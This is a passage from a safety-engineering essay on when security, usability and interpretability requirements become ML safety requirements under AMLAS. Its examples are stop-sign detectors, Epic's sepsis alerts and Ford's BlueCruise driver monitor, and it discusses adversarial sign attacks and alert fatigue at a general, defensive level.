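Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, make the same point about AMLAS's lack of detail as the survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins. The case study supplies much of what is missing for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a highway. They trace the requirements through four levels:

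- The car shall stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The perception system's error in estimating the car's sideways position shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.
- The ML component shall stay within separate limits on missed lane markings, false ones, and long runs of failed frames.
- The ML model shall have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

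Each component-level requirement follows a template that states the operating context, the metric, the threshold, the number of inputs it is measured on, the permitted probability of failure, and the degree of confidence. A table links each requirement to the one above it and to a written justification, so a reviewer can check where any number came from.

Some of the answers are incomplete. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that if errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then choose 0.889 after weighing this result against other protections in the design and offline validation results. The lower figure permits about four times as many errors, and they do not show how the other protections compensate for the additional errors. They leave the full derivations to later work.

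The last requirement also seems to contain a mistake, because it limits the mean squared error of the detected lane position to 0.66 metres, but a squared error is measured in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres the car can tolerate. Traceability makes such mistakes easier to find, though it does not prevent them.

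This work helps most with setting a criterion and recording the justification. It offers little help with deciding what belongs in the safety case, because Shahbeigi and colleagues start from a system hazard and work downwards, and they consider only performance and robustness at the model level. A team deciding whether an explanation or a screen layout is a safety requirement has to start from the candidate and look for a hazard. The team still has to rely mainly on Note 7 and its own judgement for that decision.

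### What if the hazard analysis missed something?

One objection is that this procedure shares the main weakness of AMLAS, its dependence on the hazard analysis. If nobody has thought of a hazard, the team may in good faith justify leaving out a requirement that would prevent it.

This objection is not decisive, because the team does more than compare each candidate with a fixed list of hazards. It also traces the consequences of a violation, which is itself a form of hazard analysis and can reveal hazards that are not on the list. In the energy example, the team began with a question about a car's range and discovered a new way for the car to miss a stop sign. Hawkins and colleagues require this kind of feedback. They say safety assessment is not merely a top-down process, and a team must analyse the model's outputs in detail and report any new failure modes to the system-level assessment.

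Independent reviewers can also find gaps. In the SMIRK project, industry reviewers read the requirements specification separately, each from an assigned perspective, before meeting to discuss their findings. The review led to two more robustness requirements, that the component must recognise pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance. Without the appearance requirement, the fairness concern would have been much less closely connected to the ML safety requirements.

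Borg and colleagues also used the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how much work remained, using capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose, in a made-up example, that one reviewer finds 10 problems, another finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10 problems, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about 40% of all problems. If 8 problems are about 40% of the total, the total is about 20. The two reviewers have found 14 of them, so around 6 are still undiscovered. A team could do the same for its hazard analysis by having two groups work independently and comparing their lists.

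The estimate will be too low if the reviewers share a blind spot. Two automotive engineers who have never considered attackers will both miss the problem, and their agreement will make the list look more complete than it is. Including reviewers with different backgrounds, such as security specialists and the people who will use the system, makes this less likely.

ISO 21448 addresses the same difficulty through testing. A team first verifies that the system copes with known hazardous scenarios, then explores unfamiliar scenarios to find others, which it adds to the known ones. The team must also estimate how likely the system is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found yet, and change the design if the remaining risk is too high. Each newly discovered scenario is a reason to repeat the trace for a candidate requirement that the team has left out.

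## When is a security requirement a safety requirement?

SMIRK's developers could give security a low priority because the standard they followed excludes deliberate attacks. A team whose scope includes deliberate attacks has to trace each security requirement to a hazard, as it would any other candidate safety requirement.

Security engineers usually work with three properties: confidentiality (only authorised people can read information), integrity (nobody can change data or software without permission) and availability (a system works when someone needs it). Safety engineers already care about integrity and availability, because a corrupted or missing output, whatever its cause, can lead to an accident, but they are less familiar with confidentiality.

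The British Standards Institution's code of practice *Connected automotive ecosystems* (PAS 11281, 2018) describes the traditional division of labour, in which safety protects against harm from unintentional actions and security protects against harm from malicious ones. But the harm to a pedestrian is the same either way, so the cause does not decide whether a requirement belongs in the safety case. The code adds that security problems usually make existing hazards more likely rather than create new ones, and that a hazard analysts had dismissed as not credible can become plausible. Tracing the effects of a security breach will therefore often lead to a hazard that is already on the list.

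### Five breaches, traced to the output

The stop-sign detector can serve as the example for all five.

Someone can cause a wrong output by altering the camera's input, without changing the model or the computer. They might alter a real sign or display a pattern that the detector misclassifies as a sign. The car then misses a stop sign or brakes for one that does not exist, and the hazard analysis already includes both failures.

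An attacker can poison the training data by adding or relabeling examples before training, so that the model learns a mistake. The mistake may appear only when an image contains a mark that the attacker chose. If the test data do not contain that mark, the model can pass every verification test and still fail on the road.

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who can replace that file can change how the model behaves. The evidence in the safety case concerns the file that the team tested, so none of it applies to a replacement installed in the car. BSI warns of the same problem in parts from outside suppliers, where malicious code or unauthorised changes to data could make a product operate unsafely.

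A denial-of-service attack can cause harm by delaying a component's output, even if the output is correct. In the energy example, a drop from 30 frames per second to 5 gave the car a 23% chance of confirming a stop sign too late. The attacker need not intend the harm. BSI mentions cryptocurrency mining as an activity that might cause physical harm by accident, and mining software that took over part of the car's processor could slow the detector in the same way.

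A thief who copies the model costs the manufacturer money, and one who copies a customer's recorded journeys invades that customer's privacy, but neither theft changes the detector's next output.

The first four therefore pass the AMLAS test in a self-driving car, but the mapping company that counts road signs could suffer all four without endangering anyone. A pure loss of privacy usually fails the test. BSI leaves privacy out of its code of practice, though it notes that attackers might use personal data to plan an attack. A team that wants to count a privacy requirement as a safety requirement has to describe such an attack.

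Model theft is a borderline case because it may make later attacks easier. Manufacturers keep their models secret, so researchers who test production cars normally design an attack on a publicly available model and hope that it also works on the car. Somebody with a stolen copy could design the attack on the car's own model. But an attacker can also buy the car and practise on it, so secrecy is a weak barrier. It would be better for the team to assume that attackers have the model and to test the detector on that basis. Confidentiality is then a useful extra protection, and it needs to be in the safety case only if the team's risk estimate depends on attackers not having the model.

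Even when a security requirement passes, it often belongs somewhere other than the ML model:

| Breach | A typical requirement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Detect stop signs that carry a defined range of alterations | ML model |
| Poisoned training data | Record the source of every training example and check the labels | Data requirements for the ML model |
| Modified model files | Load a model file only if its digital signature is valid | ML component |
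| Denial of service | Keep the minimum frame rate when other software is overloaded | ML component and the car's computer |
| Theft of the model or data | Encrypt stored models and recordings | Usually outside the safety case |

Training can help only with the first two, so the safety requirements for model files and frame rate are not *ML* safety requirements in the sense of AMLAS Stage 2.

### Adding attackers to the hazard analysis

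PAS 11281 recommends a risk assessment that covers hacking, manipulation of staff, tampering in the supply chain and physical attacks. The assessment should lead to security requirements that reduce the safety risk from attackers to a tolerable level. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, the technical notes of a project called TIGARS, summarise such an assessment in seven steps:

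1. Describe the system, its surroundings, and the decisions that the assessment has to support.
2. Collect the existing safety analyses and decide which threats and attackers matter.
3. Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, and resolve them.
4. Carry out a preliminary risk analysis of the system's architecture, listing hazards, vulnerabilities, causes and existing protections.
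5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability an attacker would need and the damage that would follow.
7. Review the results, check how much they depend on uncertain assumptions, and add protections.

For the fourth step, Bloomfield and colleagues adapt the hazard and operability study (Hazop), a long-established industrial safety technique. A group of experts goes through each data flow in the system and applies a list of guidewords, such as "no action", to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. The security-informed version adds security guidewords to the list and security specialists to the group.

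The TIGARS trial was simpler. It covered only the fourth step and used the standard guidewords, with malicious acts added to the possible causes. The vehicle was a modified golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land. For the camera feed to the object detector, the guideword "no action" meant that no image arrived. The group listed two possible causes, a hardware failure and somebody tampering with the lens. Both led to the same hazard, needless emergency stops. The cart could already cross-check the camera against its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The group recommended automatic checks that the camera feed was alive and the image quality adequate, which would help against both attacks and hardware failures such as a broken cable.

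Bloomfield and colleagues found that attackers who could modify the inputs or outputs of the ML components would pose a credible threat to those components. Conventional components were vulnerable too. For example, false data sent to the software that sets the target speed could make the cart hit an obstacle or stop in the middle of a junction.

The trial suggests that an ordinary hazard analysis can cover malicious causes with few additions. It is weak evidence for the whole process, because it tested only one of the seven steps, on a research vehicle that followed no automotive standard. The paper reporting the trial also predicts that industry will find PAS 11281 challenging. A revised edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), keeps the focus on security risks that could compromise safety and aligns the code with other standards for connected and automated vehicles.

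### Rating safety apart from other losses

Analysts can use ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, to sort breaches by the kind of harm they do. They describe a damage scenario and rate its impact on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety rating is based on the injury classes of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, which range from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones. The analysts then combine the impact with the feasibility of the attack to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

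The method is useful here because it keeps the categories separate. A leak of every journey a customer has made might be severe for privacy but negligible for safety, while a hidden stop sign might be severe for safety but negligible for privacy. If a company recorded only the highest rating for each scenario, both would appear as severe, and the safety team could not tell which one was severe for safety.

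A safety rating above negligible is a good reason to start the AMLAS trace, but it cannot replace the trace because it does not show whether the resulting requirement belongs to the model, the component or the wider system. It also does not give the team a numerical design target. Security analysis uses attack feasibility where a conventional safety analysis uses frequency, and the two are not interchangeable.

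### What an altered sign does to the numbers

In the energy example, the failure rate at 30 frames per second was negligible only if errors were independent. An altered sign breaks that assumption because the alteration appears in every frame. BSI makes the same point about backup components. Engineers often treat their failures as independent, but they are not independent if one attack can disable all the components.

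Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody has altered 1 stop sign in 10,000, and that the detector misses 90% of the altered signs for the whole approach. The additional risk is

1/10,000 × 0.9 = 0.00009,

or 9 missed signs per 100,000 encounters. The energy example tolerated 10 per 100,000, so altered signs alone would use nine-tenths of the allowance. A detector running at the minimum of 8 frames per second already missed about 3 per 100,000 through ordinary errors. The total of 12 would be too high. A faster processor could remove nearly all of the 3 but none of the 9. To reduce those, the team would have to train the detector to cope with altered signs or give the car a second source of information, such as a map of known stop signs.

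The least reliable number in this calculation is the 1 in 10,000 for altered signs. Last year's weather is a fair guide to how often a junction will have fog next year, but the likelihood of an attack can change quickly. According to BSI, it depends on who the attackers are, how many there are and what technology they have. If somebody released a tool that made alterations easy, the figure might rise to 1 in 1,000 within weeks, and the misses to 90 per 100,000. Attackers can also choose the junctions where a missed sign is most dangerous, and change their methods when a defence starts to work.

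The team can still measure the other part of the calculation, the share of altered signs that the detector misses. To do so, it has to decide what kind of attacker to test against. BSI describes a five-level scale from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker at level 4, such as an organised criminal group, can spend weeks on an attack and use every publicly available tool. One at level 5, such as a hostile state, can spend years and develop new methods. The team could require the detector to find at least 95% of stop signs altered by methods within reach of a chosen level, and plan how to recover from attacks beyond that level. Testers can check this threshold, though the team will have to repeat the tests as new methods appear.

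### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on four car models from best-selling US brands. They designed the alterations using three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector and two publicly available models. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather. The cars recognised unaltered signs on every run.

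In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign had no effect. In the other two, it went undetected all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The methods' inventors had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacks were not designed for. Three runs are too few to draw firm conclusions about any single combination, since an attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about once in 20. But because 84 of the 90 runs failed, these methods are unlikely to work on cars in general.

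Using 6.67% in the calculation in place of 90% would be a mistake, because an average over methods is useful only if attackers choose their methods at random. Both successes were against stop-sign detection in the same car model. For that model, two of the six combinations worked, so the average is one in three. An attacker who knew which two worked would use one of them and could expect to succeed nearly every time.

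Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may help explain the low success rate. Three of the four models remember a sign once they have detected it. When the experimenters showed these cars a sign for as little as one second and then hid it for up to a minute, the cars still responded as if it were there. An alteration therefore has to work throughout the approach to hide a sign from such a car. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one model without it resisted every attack and the vulnerable model had it.

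Memory, however, increases the risk from false signs, because the detector has to accept a false sign only once for the car to store it. Suppose, for simplicity, that an approach consists of five independent stages. An alteration that hides a sign with 90% probability at each stage will hide it throughout with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A false sign that the detector accepts with 10% probability at each stage will be accepted at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Requiring the car to remember signs therefore reduces the hazard from hidden signs but increases the hazard from false ones. The team would need a second requirement to control that increase, such as having the car confirm a sign in several frames before storing it.

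*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests false signs, which are images that people see as ordinary street graphics but a detector classifies as traffic signs. The images succeeded 97% of the time on the commercial systems of two leading car brands, with two types of sign. They succeeded 83.3% of the time on average in wider physical tests at different distances, angles and light levels. In a simulation of the whole driving system, they always caused an unnecessary emergency stop, while older methods never did. These high rates fit the expectation that it is easier to create false signs than to hide real ones, but the cars and methods differ from those in the earlier study, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

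Results on research models are a poor substitute for such tests. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that alterations along the edges of signs transfer well between recognition networks, but the methods that mostly failed on the four production cars had also transferred well in the laboratory.

How much altered signs matter to safety depends on the driver. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign, but a person could still read the altered sign through the windscreen. Resistance to these attacks might therefore be a modest safety requirement in a car with an attentive driver, but without one, a missed sign leads directly to the hazard.

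### When security and safety conflict

An urgent security patch can conflict with the need to verify changes. BSI recommends that companies decide how quickly to distribute an update based on the severity of the problem. It also recommends assessing the effect on safety before updating a safety-relevant system. This assessment may be slow for an ML component, because most of the old test results no longer apply to a retrained model.

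Suppose that retraining would prevent all 9 misses per 100,000 caused by altered signs. Suppose also that, without new tests, there is a 5% chance that the retrained model misses another 0.5% of ordinary signs, or 500 per 100,000. Releasing it untested would then add an expected 0.05 × 500 = 25 misses per 100,000, which is more than retraining prevents. If attackers had altered 1 sign in 1,000, retraining would prevent 90 misses per 100,000, and releasing the model untested would be better on average.

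Releasing a patch slowly is also risky. Attackers commonly study an update to find the weakness it fixes, as BSI notes, so an unpatched car is in more danger once other cars have the update. Safety engineers may prefer to update a few cars first and watch for problems, but this gives attackers time to exploit the weakness in the rest. BSI advises companies to keep enough staff available to revise the safety case quickly, and to document and justify any delay.

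Conflicts can also arise in the design:

- A door that stays locked when its access system fails will keep intruders out, but may trap people in a fire.
- Many cars use an internal network whose packets carry only 8 bytes, so there is no room for a digital signature on every control message.
- A backup component protects against random failures but gives attackers another target, which can cancel out much of the benefit.
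- A car that calls the emergency services automatically should do so readily after a crash, but the more readily it calls, the easier it is for attackers to flood the service with false alarms.

A filter that rejects suspicious images can create a similar problem. The golf cart made an emergency stop when it lost its camera image. If a rejected image had the same effect, an attacker who could not fool the detector could still stop the vehicle by triggering the filter. The team therefore needs a safety requirement that specifies what the vehicle does after the filter rejects an image.

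BSI's general position is that security must not weaken safety requirements. This settles the case of the locked door, where people must be able to get out. It helps less with the emergency calls, because there are safety arguments on both sides.

### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

The slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe" is the subtitle of *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013), and it has since appeared in official guidance such as *Security-informed safety* from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The slogan is false if taken literally, because some security failures don't affect safety. For example, a leak of a customer's journeys is a security failure, but it does not usually make the car any more dangerous. If the slogan were literally true, every security requirement would be a safety requirement, and the condition in AMLAS would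 not exclude any of them.

The people who use the slogan generally mean something narrower. *Security-Informed Safety*, a later paper by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues with the same main title, applies it only to safety-critical systems. NPSA explains that it means a safety case is incomplete unless it considers security. This version is compatible with AMLAS, because the team must examine security and then use the AMLAS rule to decide which security requirements go on the list of safety requirements. A requirement left off the list may still be compulsory for another reason, such as privacy law or the cybersecurity duties in the EU AI Act. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), offers a framework for arguing safety and security together over a system's life.

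The slogan is still useful because the AMLAS rule directs attention to the ML output, and a team that applies the rule carelessly could overlook attacks that start elsewhere, as they often do. BSI warns that attackers may break into an entertainment system first and use it to reach other parts of the car. Menon and Vidalis point out that a breach can also destroy the separation between safety-critical software and the rest. A team that considered only what a music player does would miss that its password rules can affect how the car responds to stop signs.

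In the second step of the nine-step test, the team assumes that the component violates one requirement while everything around it works as designed. For security requirements, the team should instead assume that an attacker can violate several requirements at once, and follow each route that this opens through the system. An attacker might, for example, cover the camera lens and also disable the lidar cross-check.

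With that change, the music player's password rules become safety requirements if the player shares a network with the stop-sign detector and nothing isolates one from the other. If the player instead sits behind a one-way gateway, which lets it receive the car's speed but send nothing back, the gateway is the safety requirement, and the team can handle the passwords in its ordinary security work.

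## When is a usability requirement a safety requirement?

An ML component that nobody has attacked can still contribute to harm through the people who use it. Consider a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. A model scores each patient's risk from the electronic record every few minutes, and a high score sends an alert to a nurse or doctor. Speed matters: *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But a correct alert helps nobody until someone acts on it, and this can go wrong in several ways:

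- A nurse misses the alert because it appears in the corner of a crowded screen.
- A nurse misreads it, for example by taking a score of 40 out of 100 for a 40% chance of sepsis.
- A doctor trusts the system too much and treats the absence of an alert as proof that the patient is well.
- Staff ignore the alert because most of the earlier ones were false. Clinicians call this alert fatigue.
- Staff act too late, because the alert went to the wrong person or the model raised it after the best time to start treatment.

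The model's output is correct in most of these cases, so only the system-risk reading of Note 7 covers all the requirements that would prevent them.

### Convenience and use errors

Manufacturers of medical devices already have to separate usability problems that can hurt someone from those that are merely annoying. Their main standard for this is IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices* (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2015). IEC (2020) combined it with an amendment to make edition 1.1. IEC planned to leave that edition unchanged until 2026, so a team should check for a successor.

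The standard covers usability only "as it relates to safety", in IEC's words. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A hazard-related use scenario is a sequence of tasks that could lead to a hazardous situation or harm. Manufacturers list the tasks, identify what users could get wrong in each, and work out the consequences. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62366 usability engineering guide* explains that the standard does not cover appearance or general satisfaction, or require a manufacturer to address a use error that cannot cause harm.

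The sepsis alert has one button that postpones an alert for ten minutes and another that cancels it for the whole hospital stay. Keeping these buttons apart is a safety requirement on the interface, because a nurse in a hurry could otherwise press the wrong one and get no more alerts about a patient who is getting worse. The colour of the menu bar, by contrast, is a matter of taste.

In the United States, manufacturers can follow *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The current final edition dates from August 2026, so teams should not rely on the 2016 text. Critical tasks are central to the FDA's approach, but Emergo by UL (2021), a consultancy, found that the agency defined them in two ways. For the device centre, a task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm.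 Under the drug centre's draft guidance, any harm was enough, including compromised medical care. A needless blood test after a false sepsis alert might make a task critical under the drug centre's definition but probably not under the device centre's.

Labelling a usability requirement as a safety requirement also adds work. BioWorld's *FDA's human factors draft draws fire for introduction of critical task concept* reports that manufacturers objected to a December 2022 FDA draft on what to include in marketing submissions because they expected it to require many more user studies. According to MedDeviceGuide, even a device with no critical tasks needs some human-factors documentation under that framework.

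### How a usability problem becomes a requirement on the model

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 patients pass through a hospital and 2% of them develop sepsis. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it raises an alert for 80% of the patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of the others. It therefore raises

- 20 × 0.80 = 16 true alerts, and
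- 980 × 0.10 = 98 false alerts.

Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or about 14%, are correct. If staff come to act on only half of the alerts, whether or not they are correct, 8 of the 20 patients with sepsis get help because of the system. Its effective sensitivity is then 40%, although testing the model on stored records would still show 80%.

False alerts cause harm when they lead staff to ignore a later, true alert for a different patient. An analyst who looked at one false alert at a time might see only a few wasted minutes and record a limit on false alerts as a convenience rather than a safety requirement.

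The hospital could raise the threshold so that the model gives fewer alerts, but it would then miss more cases. The table shows four possible thresholds. The share of alerts that staff act on is again invented, and rises as false alerts become rarer:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share acted on | Effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 30% | 27% |
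| 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 95% | 14 | 49 | 75% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 98% | 10 | 20 | 90% | 45% |

The most sensitive setting helps the fewest patients. If the hazard analysis requires the alert to bring help to at least half of the patients with sepsis, only the third setting qualifies. The team can then write two ML safety requirements, a sensitivity of at least 70% and no more than 50 false alerts per 1,000 patients. Developers can test both on stored records without involving nurses, although the limit on false alerts comes entirely from how nurses behave.

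A clearer screen layout might achieve the same result. If it led staff to act on 65% of alerts at the second setting, effective sensitivity would be 52%. The layout would then be a safety requirement on the interface, and the team could allow 98 false alerts.

All of this assumes that staff cannot tell true alerts from false ones, which is pessimistic. Suppose they act on 80% of the true alerts and 45% of the false ones. They still act on about half of all alerts, but effective sensitivity is 64%. The team cannot distinguish this hospital from the one with an effective sensitivity of 40% by counting dismissed alerts. It has to find out which of those alerts were true.

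### A sepsis alert in use

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the original version's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Alerts are most useful when clinicians have not given antibiotics in time, but only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (7%) were ones that the model flagged and clinicians had not treated in time.

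Epic replied that a higher threshold with fewer false alerts would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced alert fatigue, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed even more. A model that is poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without it needs retraining or replacing.

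The original version also had a timing problem. One of its inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation on 77,000 hospital patients in which the model looked accurate if the researchers included predictions made after clinicians had already suspected sepsis and begun testing or treating for it. The sensitivity requirement in the worked example should therefore count only alerts that arrive before staff act on their own suspicions.

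Staff can also get more alerts than they can handle when the model has not changed. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a change in the mix of patients as one possible reason, and adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. A limit on false alerts therefore needs regular checks after deployment. NHS Digital recommends a related safety requirement for the ML component, covering drift in its data.

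In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version ranked patients by risk better than the old one at every site, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

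But most of its alerts are still false. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study's figures for specificity and sepsis rates imply about 160 falsely flagged patients per 1,000 at Michigan and about 40 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The same product at the same sensitivity would therefore meet the worked example's limit of 50 at MetroHealth but reach about three times the limit at Michigan. The threshold score was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a safety requirement should specify error rates and let each site set its own score.

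The requirement should also specify what counts as one false alert. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* estimates that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that the model's second version was right for 14.5% of the hospital stays it flagged, but only about 4% of the time when each prediction was counted separately. A nurse's experience is closer to the 4% figure. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first would help considerably, but that is a requirement on the software around the model and would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

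None of these figures shows whether patients do better. Wong and colleagues did not design the 2026 study to measure deaths or other outcomes. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### A driver who satisfied the monitor

Partial automation in a car depends on a person in the same way. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked, and the crashes killed three people.

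The driver's attention was especially important because, above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid needless braking, since the sensors can misidentify a bridge or a sign as a stopped car. As with the sepsis threshold, reducing false alarms meant missing more hazards, and Ford relied on the driver to deal with them.

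A camera tracked drivers' eyes to check that they were watching the road, and triggered an alert if they looked away for five continuous seconds. Any look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the crash in San Antonio, the driver looked at the navigation screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. In between, he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

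The monitor had recorded where the San Antonio driver was looking, so a test of its gaze tracking would have found little wrong. The fault was in the rule for restarting its count of the time spent looking away. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road about 4% of the time. The NTSB contrasts this with the requirements of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. For a top rating, Euro NCAP expects an alert after three seconds of looking away, or when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds in any thirty, and the count should restart only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. He received two alerts in that time, so a stricter rule might not have saved the other driver, but it would have detected the pattern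 of repeated glances away.

In the Philadelphia crash, the driver, who had been drinking, was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the monitor classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. A safety requirement that the driver's eyes point forward is therefore too weak if the team needs the driver to see the road.

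If a car's safety depends on the driver's attention, the manufacturer has to plan for predictable lapses, whoever is to blame for them. NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, but it still recommended that Ford improve the monitor and that the federal regulator require monitors that minimise misuse. It reasoned that people are poor at supervising automation for long periods and that warnings against inattention have limited effect. IEC 62366-1 gives some support to the opposing view, that a manufacturer cannot write requirements for drivers who, like these, ignore clear instructions. Its process deals with the risks of correct use and honest mistakes. Manufacturers can use it to identify abnormal use, which includes deliberate violations, but not to assess or reduce the resulting risk.

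Better automation can even make the problem worse. The NTSB cites research which found that, in systems that need the driver's hands on the wheel, drivers stayed more engaged when the car kept to its lane less precisely, because they could feel the imperfection. A team that tightened its lane-keeping accuracy requirement might therefore get a less attentive driver. By the nine-step test, satisfying that requirement would then contribute to a hazard.

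### Who owns a requirement that no model test can verify?

Tests on stored records cannot show that nurses act on 75% of alerts. That figure depends on staffing, training and how many other alarms are sounding, which the model's manufacturer does not control. The hospital usually cannot retrain the model, and each may assume that the other has dealt with the problem. NHS Digital advises manufacturers and adopting organisations to divide these responsibilities clearly. If a manufacturer claims that it can integrate and monitor a component without the adopter's help, the adopter should ask for evidence.

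For the sepsis alert, a workable division would make the manufacturer responsible for sensitivity and false alerts, as measured on the hospital's own patients, and the hospital responsible for the share of true alerts that staff act on. That share, 75%, is an assumption in the component's safety case and a derived safety requirement for the hospital. Someone also has to be responsible for the combined result, which is that at least half of the patients with sepsis are helped, because both parties could still meet their own targets after one had changed the threshold without telling the other. The hospital's clinical safety officer is a natural choice.

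The hospital can check part of its share before the system goes live. NHS Digital wants clinicians to take part in integration testing and to judge whether the requirements work in clinical practice. Simulated shifts would reveal confusing buttons and misread scores, but small trials miss many problems. If one nurse in ten would overlook an alert, a trial in which 15 nurses each receive one has a 21% chance of finding no problem. Alert fatigue is even harder to test in advance because it develops over weeks of false alarms, which a one-day exercise will not reproduce.

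The hospital therefore has to keep measuring after deployment, which is slow. At 14 true alerts per 1,000 patients, collecting 100 would take about 7,000 patients. If staff acted on 75 of those alerts, the true response rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. A small hospital might wait a year for this estimate, so it would do well to treat complaints from nurses as an early warning, as Michigan did.

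An owner also needs to hear about failures. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when investigators contacted the company. The module that should have saved images from the San Antonio car's forward camera recorded nothing about the crash. NTSB recommends that regulators require cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and to record what the automation and the driver monitor were doing. A manufacturer that relies on drivers to supervise its system needs the same records from ordinary journeys, since most lapses of attention do not end in a crash.

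## When is interpretability a safety requirement, and how is it specified?

Whether interpretability is a safety requirement depends on who needs to understand the model and what they do with that understanding. A person who supervises an ML component can reject a wrong output only if they have some way to tell that it is wrong. A driver can see through the windscreen that the component has missed a stopped car, but a doctor reading a risk score often has no such check and may need to know why the model gave that score.

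### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

Ward and Habli call a model transparent if people can understand how it works. One test is whether a person could work out the model's output from its inputs in a reasonable time. A short decision tree passes this test, but a large neural network does not. Developers can apply a separate method to the network after training to produce a post-hoc explanation, but this is usually an approximation, so it may not match what the network did.

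Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the whole model.

| | One output | The whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | Follow one patient's values through the branches of a decision tree | Read the entire tree |
| Post-hoc explanation | List the inputs that raised this patient's score most | Train a simple tree to imitate the network, and read that |

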